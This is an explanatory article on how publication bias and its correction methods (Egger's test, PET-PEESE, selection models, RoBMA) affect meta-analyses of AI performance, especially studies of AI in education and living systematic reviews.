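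When OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts with solutions or progress in October 2026, it also disclosed how many problems it had given its model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), there were about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%. Such a figure could still leave out repeated attempts at the same problem, but Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

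The 9% depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose, and it counts partial progress as success. It is still much more useful for predicting how the model would do on the next problem than a count of 372 successes alone.

### Selection against AI

Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. Ridiculous chatbot mistakes get attention, and a critic can try fifty questions and publish the one the model got wrong. If the makers of a test keep only questions that current models fail, those models will score badly because of how the questions were chosen.

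The choice of study design can have a similar effect, for example when experiments on people and AI give participants no feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a version of their reanalysis with a more cautious title, cites a survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI, only six of which told participants whether their answers were right. If feedback helps, the literature underestimates what such teams can do, even with every study published. Tests for publication bias can't detect this, because they look for traces of missing results, and here the missing experiments were never run.

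### How a filter turns 0.20 into 0.30

Suppose AI is better than experts by a true effect of 0.20, and every study has a standard error of 0.15. An estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.29, from zero. Journals publish all the significant results and one in five of the others. Out of 100 studies, this would typically happen:

| Result | Studies run | Average estimate | Studies published |
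|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 27 | 0.39 | 27 |
| Not significant | 73 | 0.13 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 0.20 | 42 |

The published average is (27 × 0.39 + 15 × 0.13)/42, or about 0.30. This is about 50% larger than the true effect, even though every study was conducted honestly and reported correctly. *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) uses the same kind of filter to test correction methods.

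The inflation depends on the size of the studies:

inflation = SE × (1 − w) × φ(c) / P

Here w is the chance that a journal publishes a non-significant result, and P is the share of all studies that it publishes. c is the distance from the true effect to the significance threshold, in standard errors, and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at that point. In the example, the inflation is 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.328/0.412, or about 0.095. (The formula leaves out significant results in the wrong direction, which are very rare here.)

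Nearly all large studies with a standard error of 0.05 would find a significant effect, so their published average would stay at about 0.20. Published small studies with a standard error of 0.30 would average about 0.34. The filter creates a small-study effect, a pattern in which smaller studies report larger effects. Several standard methods test for this pattern.

If journals favour striking results in both directions, the published studies can exaggerate how much results vary, even when their average is correct. Suppose AI and people perform equally well in every study, and journals again publish all the significant results, whichever side wins, and one in five of the others. The average published difference is still zero. But the published results vary more than they would by chance alone, and a reviewer would estimate a τ of about 0.13 and an I² of 43%. The reviewer might then look for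 tasks at which AI is better, even though there are none.

### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A *funnel plot* shows each study as a point, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. If all the studies estimate the same effect and none are missing, about 95% of the points lie within 1.96 standard errors of the average, so the points spread out towards the bottom like an upside-down funnel. Selective reporting of positive results leaves fewer points in the lower left corner.

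In the example above, the plot would not show this, even though the published average is 50% larger than the true effect. All the studies have a standard error of 0.15, so their points lie on one horizontal line, and a reader can't see whether smaller studies report larger effects.

Judging a funnel plot's symmetry by eye is also unreliable. *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* found in simulations that plots often look lopsided by chance. With ten or fewer studies, even the highest possible value of one of the paper's asymmetry measures did not rule out chance.

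*Egger's test* replaces the eye with a regression, in which precise studies get more weight:

g(i) = b₀ + b₁ × SE(i) + e(i)

If the slope b₁ differs significantly from zero, effect size changes with study size, but the test doesn't show why. Brini and Leung insist that reviewers report a "small-study effect" rather than publication bias, because smaller studies may be less rigorous, recruit patients with more to gain or deliver a treatment more carefully. In a small AI study, researchers may have spent days adjusting the prompt to a few dozen cases.

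Hedges' g brings a technical problem of its own. Its squared standard error is roughly

SE² = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + g²/(2(n₁ + n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of AI and human scores. A large g therefore raises its own standard error, so Egger's test can find a slope when nothing is missing. The opposite error is common too, because the test often misses real bias when there are few studies or when they are all of similar size.

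### Trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE

*Trim-and-fill* tries to restore the funnel's symmetry. The program estimates how many of the most extreme studies on the crowded side have no counterpart on the other, removes them and recalculates the centre. It repeats these steps until the number stops changing. It then puts the removed studies back and adds a mirror image of each. If the centre is 0.20, a study at 0.70 gets an invented counterpart at −0.30. The corrected effect is the average of the real and invented studies.

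The trim-and-fill method assumes that the missing studies had the most extreme results on one side, but journals that select on significance mainly reject results near zero. The method also treats any lopsidedness in the results as a sign of missing studies, whatever caused it.

*PET-PEESE* uses regression instead. PET, the precision-effect test, is the same regression as Egger's, but the analyst reads off the intercept b₀. This is the predicted effect in an imaginary study so large that its standard error is zero. PEESE replaces SE with SE²:

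g(i) = b₀ + b₁ × SE(i)² + e(i)

The analyst uses PEESE's intercept if PET's differs significantly from zero (usually at the 10% level), and PET's if it doesn't. There are two equations because selection inflates results differently depending on whether there is a real effect. If there is no real effect, the inflation grows in proportion to the standard error, so a straight line fits. If there is a real effect, the largest studies are significant anyway and hardly inflated, so the line should be nearly flat where standard errors are small and then rise.

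If the published studies were split equally among the three sizes above, the averages would be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.34. PET would estimate 0.17, a slight overcorrection, and PEESE would estimate 0.20, which is correct. But this is an ideal case, with one true effect and large studies that fix the left end of the line. If all the studies are small, the analyst has to extend the line far beyond the data, and a small change in slope changes the intercept a lot.

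### Counting significant results

A third group of methods tests whether too many results are significant, without considering study size. In the example, 27% of the studies researchers ran had significant results, compared with 64% of the published ones.

A reviewer sees only the 64% and has to estimate the expected share of significant results from the same biased results. Older tests of excess significance calculate it from the published average. With 0.30 in place of the true 0.20, the expected share would be about half, and most of the discrepancy would disappear. *Z-curve* instead estimates the expected share from the significant results alone. If many of them only just passed the threshold, the studies probably had little chance of reaching significance, and many nonsignificant results are probably missing.

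The *caliper test* is simpler. It compares the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below it. The two should be similar if there is no selective reporting. The test can detect a sudden jump at the threshold, but it doesn't measure how much selective reporting inflates the average.

*Selection models* go further and estimate the filter and the true effects together. For a published study with result g(i), the model is

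f(g(i)) = ω(p) × N(g(i); μ, SE² + τ²) / A(i)

N is the bell curve that a random-effects model would predict without selection. ω is the relative chance of publication. It is 1 for significant results, and the analyst estimates it for the others. A(i) is the overall chance of publication for a study of that size, 0.41 in the example. The analyst finds the values of μ, τ and ω that make the published results most likely. With enough studies, this would recover the true effect of 0.20 and the one-in-five rule, even though PET-PEESE cannot be used here because all the studies are the same size.

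Such a model depends on two assumptions, one about how the true effects are distributed and one about how the chance of publication varies between studies. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, simulated a case in which both were wrong. The true average was 0, the effects did not follow a bell curve, and the chance of publication rose gradually with a study's statistical power. Half of the non-significant results were missing, which raised the published average to 0.13. The model's estimates implied that non-significant results were *more* likely to be published than significant ones, and its corrected average was 0.17, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.13.

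*Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* (2020) raises the same concern about another selection model, whose results depend on a mechanism that reviewers usually don't know. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) repeats sensible advice from an earlier simulation study to try several plausible filters and report how much the answer changes.

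### Averaging over the corrections

Reviewers who can choose among all these methods may pick the one whose answer they like. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, avoids the choice by running many models and averaging them. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, use 36. Each model assumes that there is or isn't an average effect, and that the true effects do or don't vary. Each also assumes one of nine things about bias: none, one of six selection filters, PET or PEESE. Half of the initial weight goes to the models without bias and half to the others. The data then change the weights:

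weight(k) = prior(k) × P(data | k) / Σ prior(j) × P(data | j)

averaged effect = Σ weight(k) × estimate(k)

Suppose only two models are averaged, with equal initial weights. One assumes no selective reporting and estimates an effect of 0.30, and the other assumes selective reporting and estimates 0.20. If the data are four times as likely under the second model, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the averaged effect is 0.22.

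The result still depends on which filters are in the set. Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. Under an earlier version of RoBMA, which allowed only for filters that favour significant results in either direction, the data were about 98 times as likely if the effect was real as if it wasn't. Adding filters that favour only positive results reduced the ratio to 1.9. When PET and PEESE were included as well, the data were about twice as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

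Reviews of AI research may need filters that model a preference for positive results, for all significant results, and perhaps for negative results, since a company may publish only its successes and a critic only failures. The six standard filters allow for the first two preferences, but none is specific to the third. A reviewer who suspects a preference for negative results would have to reverse the sign of the effects or specify a new filter.

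### Few studies and large differences

Bartoš and colleagues tested their method on the 15 psychology topics with replications across many laboratories. They also compared it with other methods in 1,620 simulated conditions:

| Method | Average effect relative to the replications | False alarms in simulations without a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random-effects average, no correction | 2.6 times as large | 65% |
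| Trim-and-fill | 2.3 times | 60% |
| Selection model with one threshold | 2.2 times | 26% |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 times | 29% |
| RoBMA | 1.2 times | 9% |

Trim-and-fill removed very little of the inflation. RoBMA did best, but partly because it seldom reaches a conclusion. It counted a finding as real only if the data were more than ten times as likely with an effect as without one, while the other methods used the usual 5% significance level. RoBMA was inconclusive on six of the eight topics where the replication found an effect. Its intervals were also too narrow and missed the intended 95% coverage by an average of 17 percentage points. In simulations where researchers had strongly manipulated their analyses to reach significance, RoBMA corrected too much.

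The developers of a method often design the simulations used to test it. Bartoš and colleagues instead used four sets of simulations from earlier studies, although two members of the team had helped to design one of them. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) proposes a shared collection of simulated data on which anyone can test any method. The first version is not a fully independent check, because Bartoš is a developer of RoBMA and it uses the same four sets, but others can rerun it. In that version, nearly every method was almost as likely to report a significant effect when there was none as when there was one; RoBMA was the exception. Non-significant corrected results were more informative than significant ones.

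Corrections for selective reporting work poorly under conditions that are common in reviews of AI. According to Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, PET-PEESE becomes especially unreliable when heterogeneity (τ) is 0.5 or more, when there are ten or fewer studies, or when all the studies are small. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 comparison of human-AI combinations with the better of people or AI alone, τ was about 1.1. Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, extended RoBMA to studies with several results each, which AI experiments often have. In their main simulations, τ went no higher than 0.4, and at that level the method already tended to underestimate effects when selection was extreme.

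Having few studies also makes the uncorrected average less reliable. *A confidence interval robust to publication bias for random-effects meta-analysis* (2020) found that in several simulated settings with publication bias and few studies, the standard 95% interval contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

More studies would help less than one might expect. Schimmack simulated publication bias in literatures of up to 1,000 studies and recorded how often a selection model detected it. In the last column, the chance of publication rises gradually with power, which is probably more realistic than a sudden step at the threshold:

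| False positives among significant results | Studies | Bias detected, sudden step | Bias detected, gradual filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77% | 37% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 67% |
| 40% | 100 | 36% | 7% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 43% | 10% |

Z-curve, which Schimmack co-developed and favours, did better with the gradual filter in most conditions but still missed the bias most of the time when many of the results were false positives. For most reviews, finding no evidence of publication bias is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Schimmack suggests that reviewers instead report the largest amount of bias consistent with the data. That is a good idea, but with the 12 or 13 studies in a typical review of AI, that amount will often be large.

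Different corrections can also lead to different conclusions about a whole field. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* reports that one team found little inflation in psychology when it chose a correction for each meta-analysis based on its heterogeneity, while RoBMA often showed a good deal.

### When a new model looks like publication bias

The regression methods assume that study size would be unrelated to the true effect if nothing were missing. AI research can easily break this assumption. Randomised trials tend to test older models, and a quick study of a new model may have only a few dozen cases. Take a constructed example in which every study appears:

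| Studies | Standard error | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Large trials of an old model | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Small studies of a new model | 0.25 | 0.5 |

PET fits a line through these points with a slope of (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.25 − 0.05) = 2 and an intercept of 0.1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0. The corrected effect is therefore zero, although no study is missing and both models did better than people. PEESE would give 0.08, but the analyst would keep the PET estimate because PET's intercept isn't significant. With five studies of each kind, Egger's test would give a z of about 3.5, and many reviewers would report strong evidence of publication bias.

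A selection model would probably be less wrong. Both effects are two standard errors from zero, so chance would put about half of the results on each side of the significance threshold, with no gap among the non-significant results. But the model would still assume that the two AI systems' effects come from one bell curve and estimate a single average for both.

The obvious remedy is to add the model version to the regression:

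g(i) = b₀ + b₁ × SE(i) + b₂ × new(i) + e(i)

Here new(i) is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one. This doesn't work for the example as it stands, because every large study tested the old model and every small one tested the new model. A slope of 2 with no difference between versions fits the data perfectly, and so does a difference of 0.4 between versions with no slope, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

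One large study of the new model would help more than another twenty small ones. If it found an effect of about 0.5, the improvement would be real. If it found 0.1, the small studies' results would be inflated, possibly because similar studies found little or no effect and were never published. A large study may cost very little if a computer can score the tasks.

When study size and model version overlap less neatly, an analyst can include both. Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers show how to do this in a selection model, by replacing the single average μ with a separate prediction for each study:

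θ(i) = μ + β × version(i)

The rest of the selection model stays the same, so the analyst estimates the version's effect and the publication filter at the same time. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025), a guide to a free statistics program, confirms that users can combine corrections for publication bias with meta-regression. Berger and colleagues' analysis of feedback was a RoBMA regression of this kind. An analyst could add a release date or a capability index score in the same way.

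The main obstacle is the small number of studies. Brini and Leung repeat Cochrane's rule of thumb that a meta-regression needs at least ten studies for each feature it includes. Including both model version and standard error would therefore require about twenty studies, more than the feedback and empathy analyses had.

Model change can also hide publication bias. Suppose the old model's true effect is 0.1, but journals publish only the small studies that happened to find about 0.5. Later, large studies of a new model, whose true effect is 0.5, also find about 0.5. The funnel plot would look symmetrical and Egger's test would not detect asymmetry, yet the old model's published effect would be five times its true effect. A reviewer could discover the bias only by comparing large and small studies of the same model.

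## What bias correction did to the evidence on AI in education

Researchers have tested these corrections on AI research most thoroughly in education. Most education studies measure whether students learn more with AI than without it, so they don't show whether AI teaches better than a teacher. A reviewer therefore can't use their effect sizes to compare AI with people. Kaliisa and colleagues are an exception, because they compared AI feedback with human feedback.

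Small, quick studies and selective publication are common in research on AI in both education and medicine. An unfair comparison group, such as students who got no help or doctors without their usual equipment, also distorts results in both fields. But selective publication may not favour the same results in each. In education it usually favours findings that AI helps, while a study comparing AI with doctors can attract attention whichever performs better.

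### An average of 0.867

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis in a Springer Nature journal, covering 51 studies that compared students who used ChatGPT with students who didn't. Wang and Fan reported an average effect of 0.867 on learning performance, 0.456 on students' perception of their learning and 0.457 on higher-order thinking. They recommended broad use of ChatGPT at various grade levels.

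An effect of 0.867 would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81% of the comparison group. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) estimate that school closures set pupils back 0.12 standard deviations, or about 30% of a school year. At that rate, 0.867 equals more than two school years of learning. Yet according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), Wang and Fan held that the benefits took only four to eight weeks to appear. The conversion is rough, because students can gain much more on a test of what they have just practised than on a broad school test, but an effect this large still needed checking.

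František Bartoš, one of RoBMA's developers, and his co-authors soon published a reanalysis of the results, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (2025). After they corrected for publication bias, all three effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. ChatGPT may still have helped, but the published studies do not establish that it did.

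The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. The retraction notice, quoted in Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. It does not give publication bias as the reason. Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal's enquiries. By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited theirs more than 500 times, and it had nearly half a million readers.

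In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway had asked for editorial action, complaining of inconsistent reporting and many errors in copying data from the original studies. As Plagiarism Today describes the complaint, Wang and Fan's own chart of results implied an average closer to 0.5 than to 0.867. If so, about two fifths of the headline effect came from errors unrelated to missing studies. The retraction therefore doesn't show whether the bias correction was right.

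### 1,840 results from 67 reviews

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* (Yeo and Lansford, 2025) reported a larger effect than Wang and Fan did. It reviewed 228 studies and found a correlation of 0.530 between AI use and cognitive outcomes, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

Bartoš and his co-authors next examined the wider literature in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), which they call a meta-meta-analysis, by combining 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. They used the results of individual studies instead of the 67 averages. This matters because selective publication acts on individual studies, and averaging hides most of its traces, such as a gap in results just below the significance threshold.

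The team found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The corrected average effect was 0.196 (95% credible interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected estimate, which must therefore have been around 0.6. The average student using AI would do better than about 73% of the comparison group if the effect were 0.6, but better than only 58% if it were 0.196.

The lower limit of exactly zero probably comes from the method. RoBMA averages over many models, some of which fix the average effect at zero. If those models keep more than about 2.5% of the total weight, the lower limit will usually be zero, even if the estimates from the other models are clearly positive. The interval shows that the team couldn't rule out an average effect of zero, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

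The prediction interval runs from −1.521 to 1.908, which implies a τ of about 0.87. If the true effects are normally distributed, about 41% are negative and 36% are above 0.5. Bartoš and his co-authors looked for subgroups of studies with consistent benefits and found none.

The prediction interval shows what the next study in this literature might report, which may be quite different from a tool's effect on students. Mistakes in the data and unfair comparisons also spread results out, and a random-effects model treats that spread as real variation between studies. The interval therefore doesn't mean that AI tools harm learning in four classrooms out of ten.

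Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, called it "crazy" for such reviews to average over every use of AI in education, Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*. She compared it to asking whether maths education works, when the answer depends on how the teacher teaches. Her objection applies equally to the corrected and uncorrected averages. But Bartoš and his co-authors don't recommend using 0.196 as a guide. According to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, they consider it plausible that AI helps students learn, but find the current evidence too weak to support recommendations.

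### Studies before and after 2023

The meta-meta-analysis found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the earlier studies almost all tested older software, such as automated tutors and grammar checkers. The later ones tested a mixture of older software and language models. This is some evidence that language models did not make AI several times as good for learning, since the later studies would probably have shown a clear rise if they had.

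It is much weaker evidence about smaller improvements. Suppose there were 300 independent studies in each period, with a τ of 0.87. Even with no chance error within the studies, the standard error of the difference would be

0.87 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.07

The 95% margin of error would then be about ±0.14, so the analysis could easily miss an improvement of 0.10, half the corrected average. Correcting each period for publication bias would add more uncertainty.

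The comparison also can't show whether language models have improved since 2023, because it groups early and recent ones together. Few of the studies, if any, include the 2026 models because of the evaluation lag.

Even a precise comparison of old and new models would not measure the models' ability. If a newer model writes a better essay for a student, the student may learn less by handing it in. In Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that students seem likelier to learn from AI if it helps them make sense of unfamiliar material than if it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Comparison groups may also have changed, since students who are supposed to work without AI can now use it at home.

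Tests of a model's own answers measure its progress more directly. But even gains as large as those on the US medical licensing questions may not change how much students learn.

### Faults that correction can't repair

Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, looked for other problems by auditing 14 meta-analyses of AI in education and a sample of the studies they included. Barshay counts 39 such meta-analyses, all reporting substantial benefits. The 14 have more than 3,000 citations in total, but they may not be typical of the other 25.

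O'Neill found statistics that could not be correct and references that appeared to be invented. Some studies cited papers on generative AI dated before the technology was public, and some links led to unrelated work. Many studies also had unsuitable comparison groups. In one, nursing students studied for three hours a week with an instructor who used AI, while the comparison group had no study sessions. In another, students who played video games and answered AI-generated questions did better than students who did neither. Another study measured whether students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot, which isn't a measure of learning.

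Publication bias corrections can't detect an unfair comparison. Suppose an AI tool does nothing for learning, but the students who use it also get extra teaching worth 0.40 standard deviations. If researchers publish every study, the results will scatter evenly around 0.40. The funnel plot will look symmetrical, Egger's test will usually be non-significant, and the corrected effect will still be about 0.40.

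Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked how common this problem is among the studies in Wang and Fan's review and in an earlier ChatGPT review by Deng and colleagues, which had found an effect of 0.70. From Wang and Fan's list they had to drop a duplicate, a retracted study, an article that compared no groups and a meta-analysis. They also left out two studies in which students never used ChatGPT themselves.

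In the remaining 46 comparisons, they checked whether both groups had the same general teaching methods, learning time and test practice. Only 3 comparisons clearly met all three conditions, and 26 gave too little information to tell. In the other 17, teaching methods clearly differed, and in 16 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group.

The final tests had problems too. In 8 of the 36 comparisons that measured learning directly, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the test, which is like comparing an open-book exam with a closed-book one. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 18 of the other 28, but only 2 of those 18 clearly met all three conditions. Lawson and colleagues caution that too much information is missing to tell whether the unfair comparisons produced the larger gains.

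Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues had already warned in *ChatGPT in Education* that Deng and colleagues' average might be uninterpretable, because studies often don't separate the effect of a technology from the effect of the teaching that comes with it. Even a study that is fair to both groups can use a narrow test. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examined the outcome measures in studies from two meta-analyses and found that only 12% used standardised achievement tests and 10% measured real-life results such as course grades. Tests that researchers write themselves may closely match what the AI group practised.

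One of O'Neill's findings does concern publication bias. About two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education invited research on its benefits. If these calls discourage researchers from submitting disappointing results, analysts can use a selection model to try to estimate how many are missing. But if the calls lead researchers to design studies likely to favor AI, every result may be published, leaving no missing results for the model to detect.

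| Fault | Can a correction for publication bias help? | What else a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers or journals hold back disappointing results | Partly | Look for registered but unpublished studies |
| The AI group got extra teaching or practice | No | Exclude the study or code the difference |
| The AI group used AI during the test | No | Analyse it as performance with AI, not learning |
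| The same study appears twice | No | Match studies by participants and data |
| The reviewer copied a number wrongly | No | Extract the data again from the original paper |
| The statistics are impossible | No | Ask for the raw data or exclude the study |

A correction for publication bias can also reduce the effect of these other faults by accident. If the smallest studies also have the least fair comparisons, they will report larger effects, and PET-PEESE will lower the average. The result may be closer to the truth, but the reviewer will wrongly attribute the whole change to missing studies. Some of the "severe publication bias" in the 1,840 results may come from unfair comparisons in small studies.

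### How far to trust the corrected average

The corrected average also depends on how Lawson and colleagues handled overlapping reviews. They found that 31 of the 51 articles in Wang and Fan's review were also in Deng and colleagues'. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) quotes the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who noticed that Wang and Fan had copied Deng and colleagues' search terms, including the spelling mistakes, which likely explains the overlap.

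If each review gives its studies equal weight, the correlation between two averages is roughly

shared studies / √(studies in the first review × studies in the second)

The two reviews include 51 and 62 studies and share 31, an overlap of about 0.55. If all 39 positive meta-analyses overlapped this much, they would provide about as much information as two independent ones. The typical overlap is probably smaller, but "39 out of 39" still greatly exaggerates how often researchers have confirmed the finding.

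*A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) found an average effect of 0.573 across 22 publications. The three ChatGPT reviews cover similar periods, but their average effects range from 0.57 to 0.87, probably in part because the reviewers chose different studies and outcomes.

In the meta-meta-analysis, the same study could be included more than once if several reviews covered it. Working with individual results makes duplicates easier to find, but two reviewers may have calculated different effect sizes from the same experiment. Reviewers' copying errors also stay in the data unless someone checks the results against the original papers.

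The choice of correction method is a larger source of uncertainty. In Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, Schimmack argues that RoBMA can shrink a real effect twice. In his example, the true average effect is 0.20. RoBMA first assumes that small effects are more likely than large ones, which might lower the estimate to 0.10 when the data are weak. If models that assume no average effect then get half the weight, the final estimate is 0.05.

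With 1,840 results, the initial assumption should matter little, but the second kind of shrinkage could still be noticeable. If the zero-effect models had a fifth of the weight, the estimate from the other models alone would be about 0.25 instead of 0.196. That is still far below 0.6, so this shrinkage can't explain most of the reduction.

The extreme heterogeneity is a more serious problem. τ is about 0.87, well above the levels at which PET-PEESE becomes unreliable and at which RoBMA tends to underestimate effects when selection is extreme. Selection in the education literature appears to be extreme, so 0.196 may be too low. Faults such as extra teaching for the AI group would make it too high. The true average benefit is very probably well below the uncorrected 0.6, but the second decimal place of the corrected estimate is not reliable.

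Bias correction doesn't remove every effect in education. Luskova and colleagues applied RoBMA and several other methods to studies of school closures. Some methods found signs of selective reporting, but a learning loss of about 0.12 standard deviations remained. RoBMA and a second method with different assumptions gave nearly the same estimate.

Narrower reviews of AI also find positive effects and no signs of bias. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers programming. When the team left out one study at a time, the average effect on learning ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. Egger's test found no asymmetry (p = 0.585), and trim-and-fill added no studies. These tests often miss real bias, so the result is only mildly reassuring. In mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continuously updated review, reports a corrected effect of 0.50 (0.00 to 0.72)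 and slight evidence against publication bias. The mathematics figure is well above the corrected average for all subjects, and the programming figures are at or below it. Both are compatible with the broader analysis, which has a wide prediction interval.

O'Neill is excluding weak studies instead of correcting for them. O'Neill's preliminary meta-analysis of 44 well-designed experiments gives an average effect of roughly zero, according to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), a republication of Barshay's article. The effects range from very helpful to very harmful. If they vary as much as those in the meta-meta-analysis, the average has a 95% margin of error of at least ±0.26, so a result near zero is compatible with 0.196.

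Choosing good studies avoids most unfair comparisons, but it can't recover well-designed experiments that nobody published. It also leaves few studies to pool. Susanna Loeb, an education professor at Stanford, told The Hechinger Report that her team had collected almost 900 studies and found only 20 good enough for its evidence summary. Walker and colleagues, whose team includes Loeb, had raised the number to 52 by November 2026. Loeb still thinks it is too early for a meta-analysis that would be useful to teachers or school leaders.

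## Reviews that are updated continuously

A meta-analysis starts to go out of date as soon as its team stops searching for studies. *LLAMA LIMA*, the continuously updated review of AI in mathematics teaching, gives two examples from its own field. A survey of ChatGPT in mathematics education, published in February 2025, covered studies up to May 2024 and discussed weaknesses that newer versions had mostly overcome. A meta-analysis from November 2025 relied on a search from November 2024 and included only three experiments on generative AI in secondary mathematics.

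Medical researchers struggled to keep reviews current long before ChatGPT. According to *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, many reviews are out of date on the day they appear, and teams update only a minority of them within two years, partly because an update can take as much work as a new review. In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) proposed the living review, a systematic review whose team repeats the search, redoes the analysis and republishes the results on a schedule. Few teams tried this at first, but researchers published more living reviews in 2020 and 2021, during the covid pandemic, than in all the years before.

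### What a living review has to disclose

Readers of a living review cannot assume that the text is final, as they can with an ordinary review. They need to know which version they have, what has changed and whether anyone is still working on it. Early guidance on reporting was incomplete. *Methods and guidance on conducting, reporting, publishing, and appraising living systematic reviews* found six papers with advice on reporting, which together covered 13 of the 27 items in PRISMA, the standard checklist for systematic reviews. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* showed that teams were also inconsistent in how they counted studies from one version to the next.

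*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, which Akl, Khabsa and colleagues published in 2024, adds four items to the checklist. A team should report

- its schedule and other settings for the living mode,
- any changes to the methods since the last version,
- any changes to the results,
- the authors of each version and what each of them did.

The team should also keep a status notice up to date after publishing each version. According to PRISMA's website, the extension was designed mainly for reviews of health treatments but can be used for other subjects, so it can apply to AI.

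When the average in a living review moves from 0.57 to 0.52, the cause may be new studies, a new rule about which studies count, or a corrected mistake. Only the first is new evidence. Changing a rule is riskier in a living review than in an ordinary one because the team already knows the current average and can guess which way the new rule would push it. Good practice is to write the new rule down before looking at its effect, apply it to all the old studies as well, and show the result under both rules for at least one version.

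PRISMA-LSR is a reporting standard, so a team can report bad decisions and still comply. It doesn't set how often to search or when to stop. A team could reasonably stop when new studies no longer change the answer, or when nobody needs the answer any more. With AI, people will often stop needing the answer while new studies are still changing it.

### LLAMA LIMA from January to November 2026

Anselm Strohmaier and three colleagues at the University of Education Freiburg run the review *LLAMA LIMA*. They search the literature every two months and publish a new version in the months between. The second version used a search from 2 February 2026 and came out in March. The included experiments compare students who had generative AI with students who didn't.

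The first version included 15 studies. The average effect was 0.42 in Version 2 (21 studies), 0.40 in Version 3 (24 studies), 0.57 in Version 5 (34 studies) and 0.52 in Version 6, from November 2026 (37 studies). The 95% credible interval narrowed from 0.13–0.72 in Version 2 to 0.32–0.72 in Version 6.

The jump between Versions 3 and 5 is large for a review of this size. If every study had equal weight, the ten additional studies would have had to average nearly 1.0 to produce it. Better AI could be the reason, but so could changes in how the team searched for studies. Version 2 searched only Scopus, a database of academic publications. By Version 6, the team also searched OpenAlex by meaning, which may find different kinds of studies.

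Version 6 added five studies and removed two. One of the two, by Dubey and colleagues, had used another group's data without saying so, which the Freiburg team confirmed by writing to both groups. The other, by Luo and colleagues, had a control group with some access to AI. The team attributes this removal to a stricter inclusion rule in one place and to its own coding mistake in another. PRISMA-LSR has separate items for changed methods and changed results partly so that readers can tell such explanations apart. The team also doesn't report how much of the fall from 0.57 to 0.52 came from the removals and how much from the new studies.

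An ordinary journal article would probably have kept both studies. Most meta-analysts move on after publication, and a retraction like the one in education comes only when errors discredit the whole paper. The Freiburg team could take out one study and recalculate. It also has a procedure for studies that look untrustworthy, for example because they cite papers that don't exist. All the team members assess the study independently, then they write to its authors and exclude it if nobody answers. They can restore an excluded study if its authors later explain the problem.

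Frequent publication introduces new mistakes. The results section of Version 3 reported 0.40 from 24 studies, but the discussion still gave Version 2's figures, 0.42 from 21 studies. Anyone who quoted the discussion would have unknowingly used outdated figures.

The team plans to retire the review eventually and publish a permanent version, but as of Version 2 it had not set a date or condition for doing so.

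### Moderators that come and go

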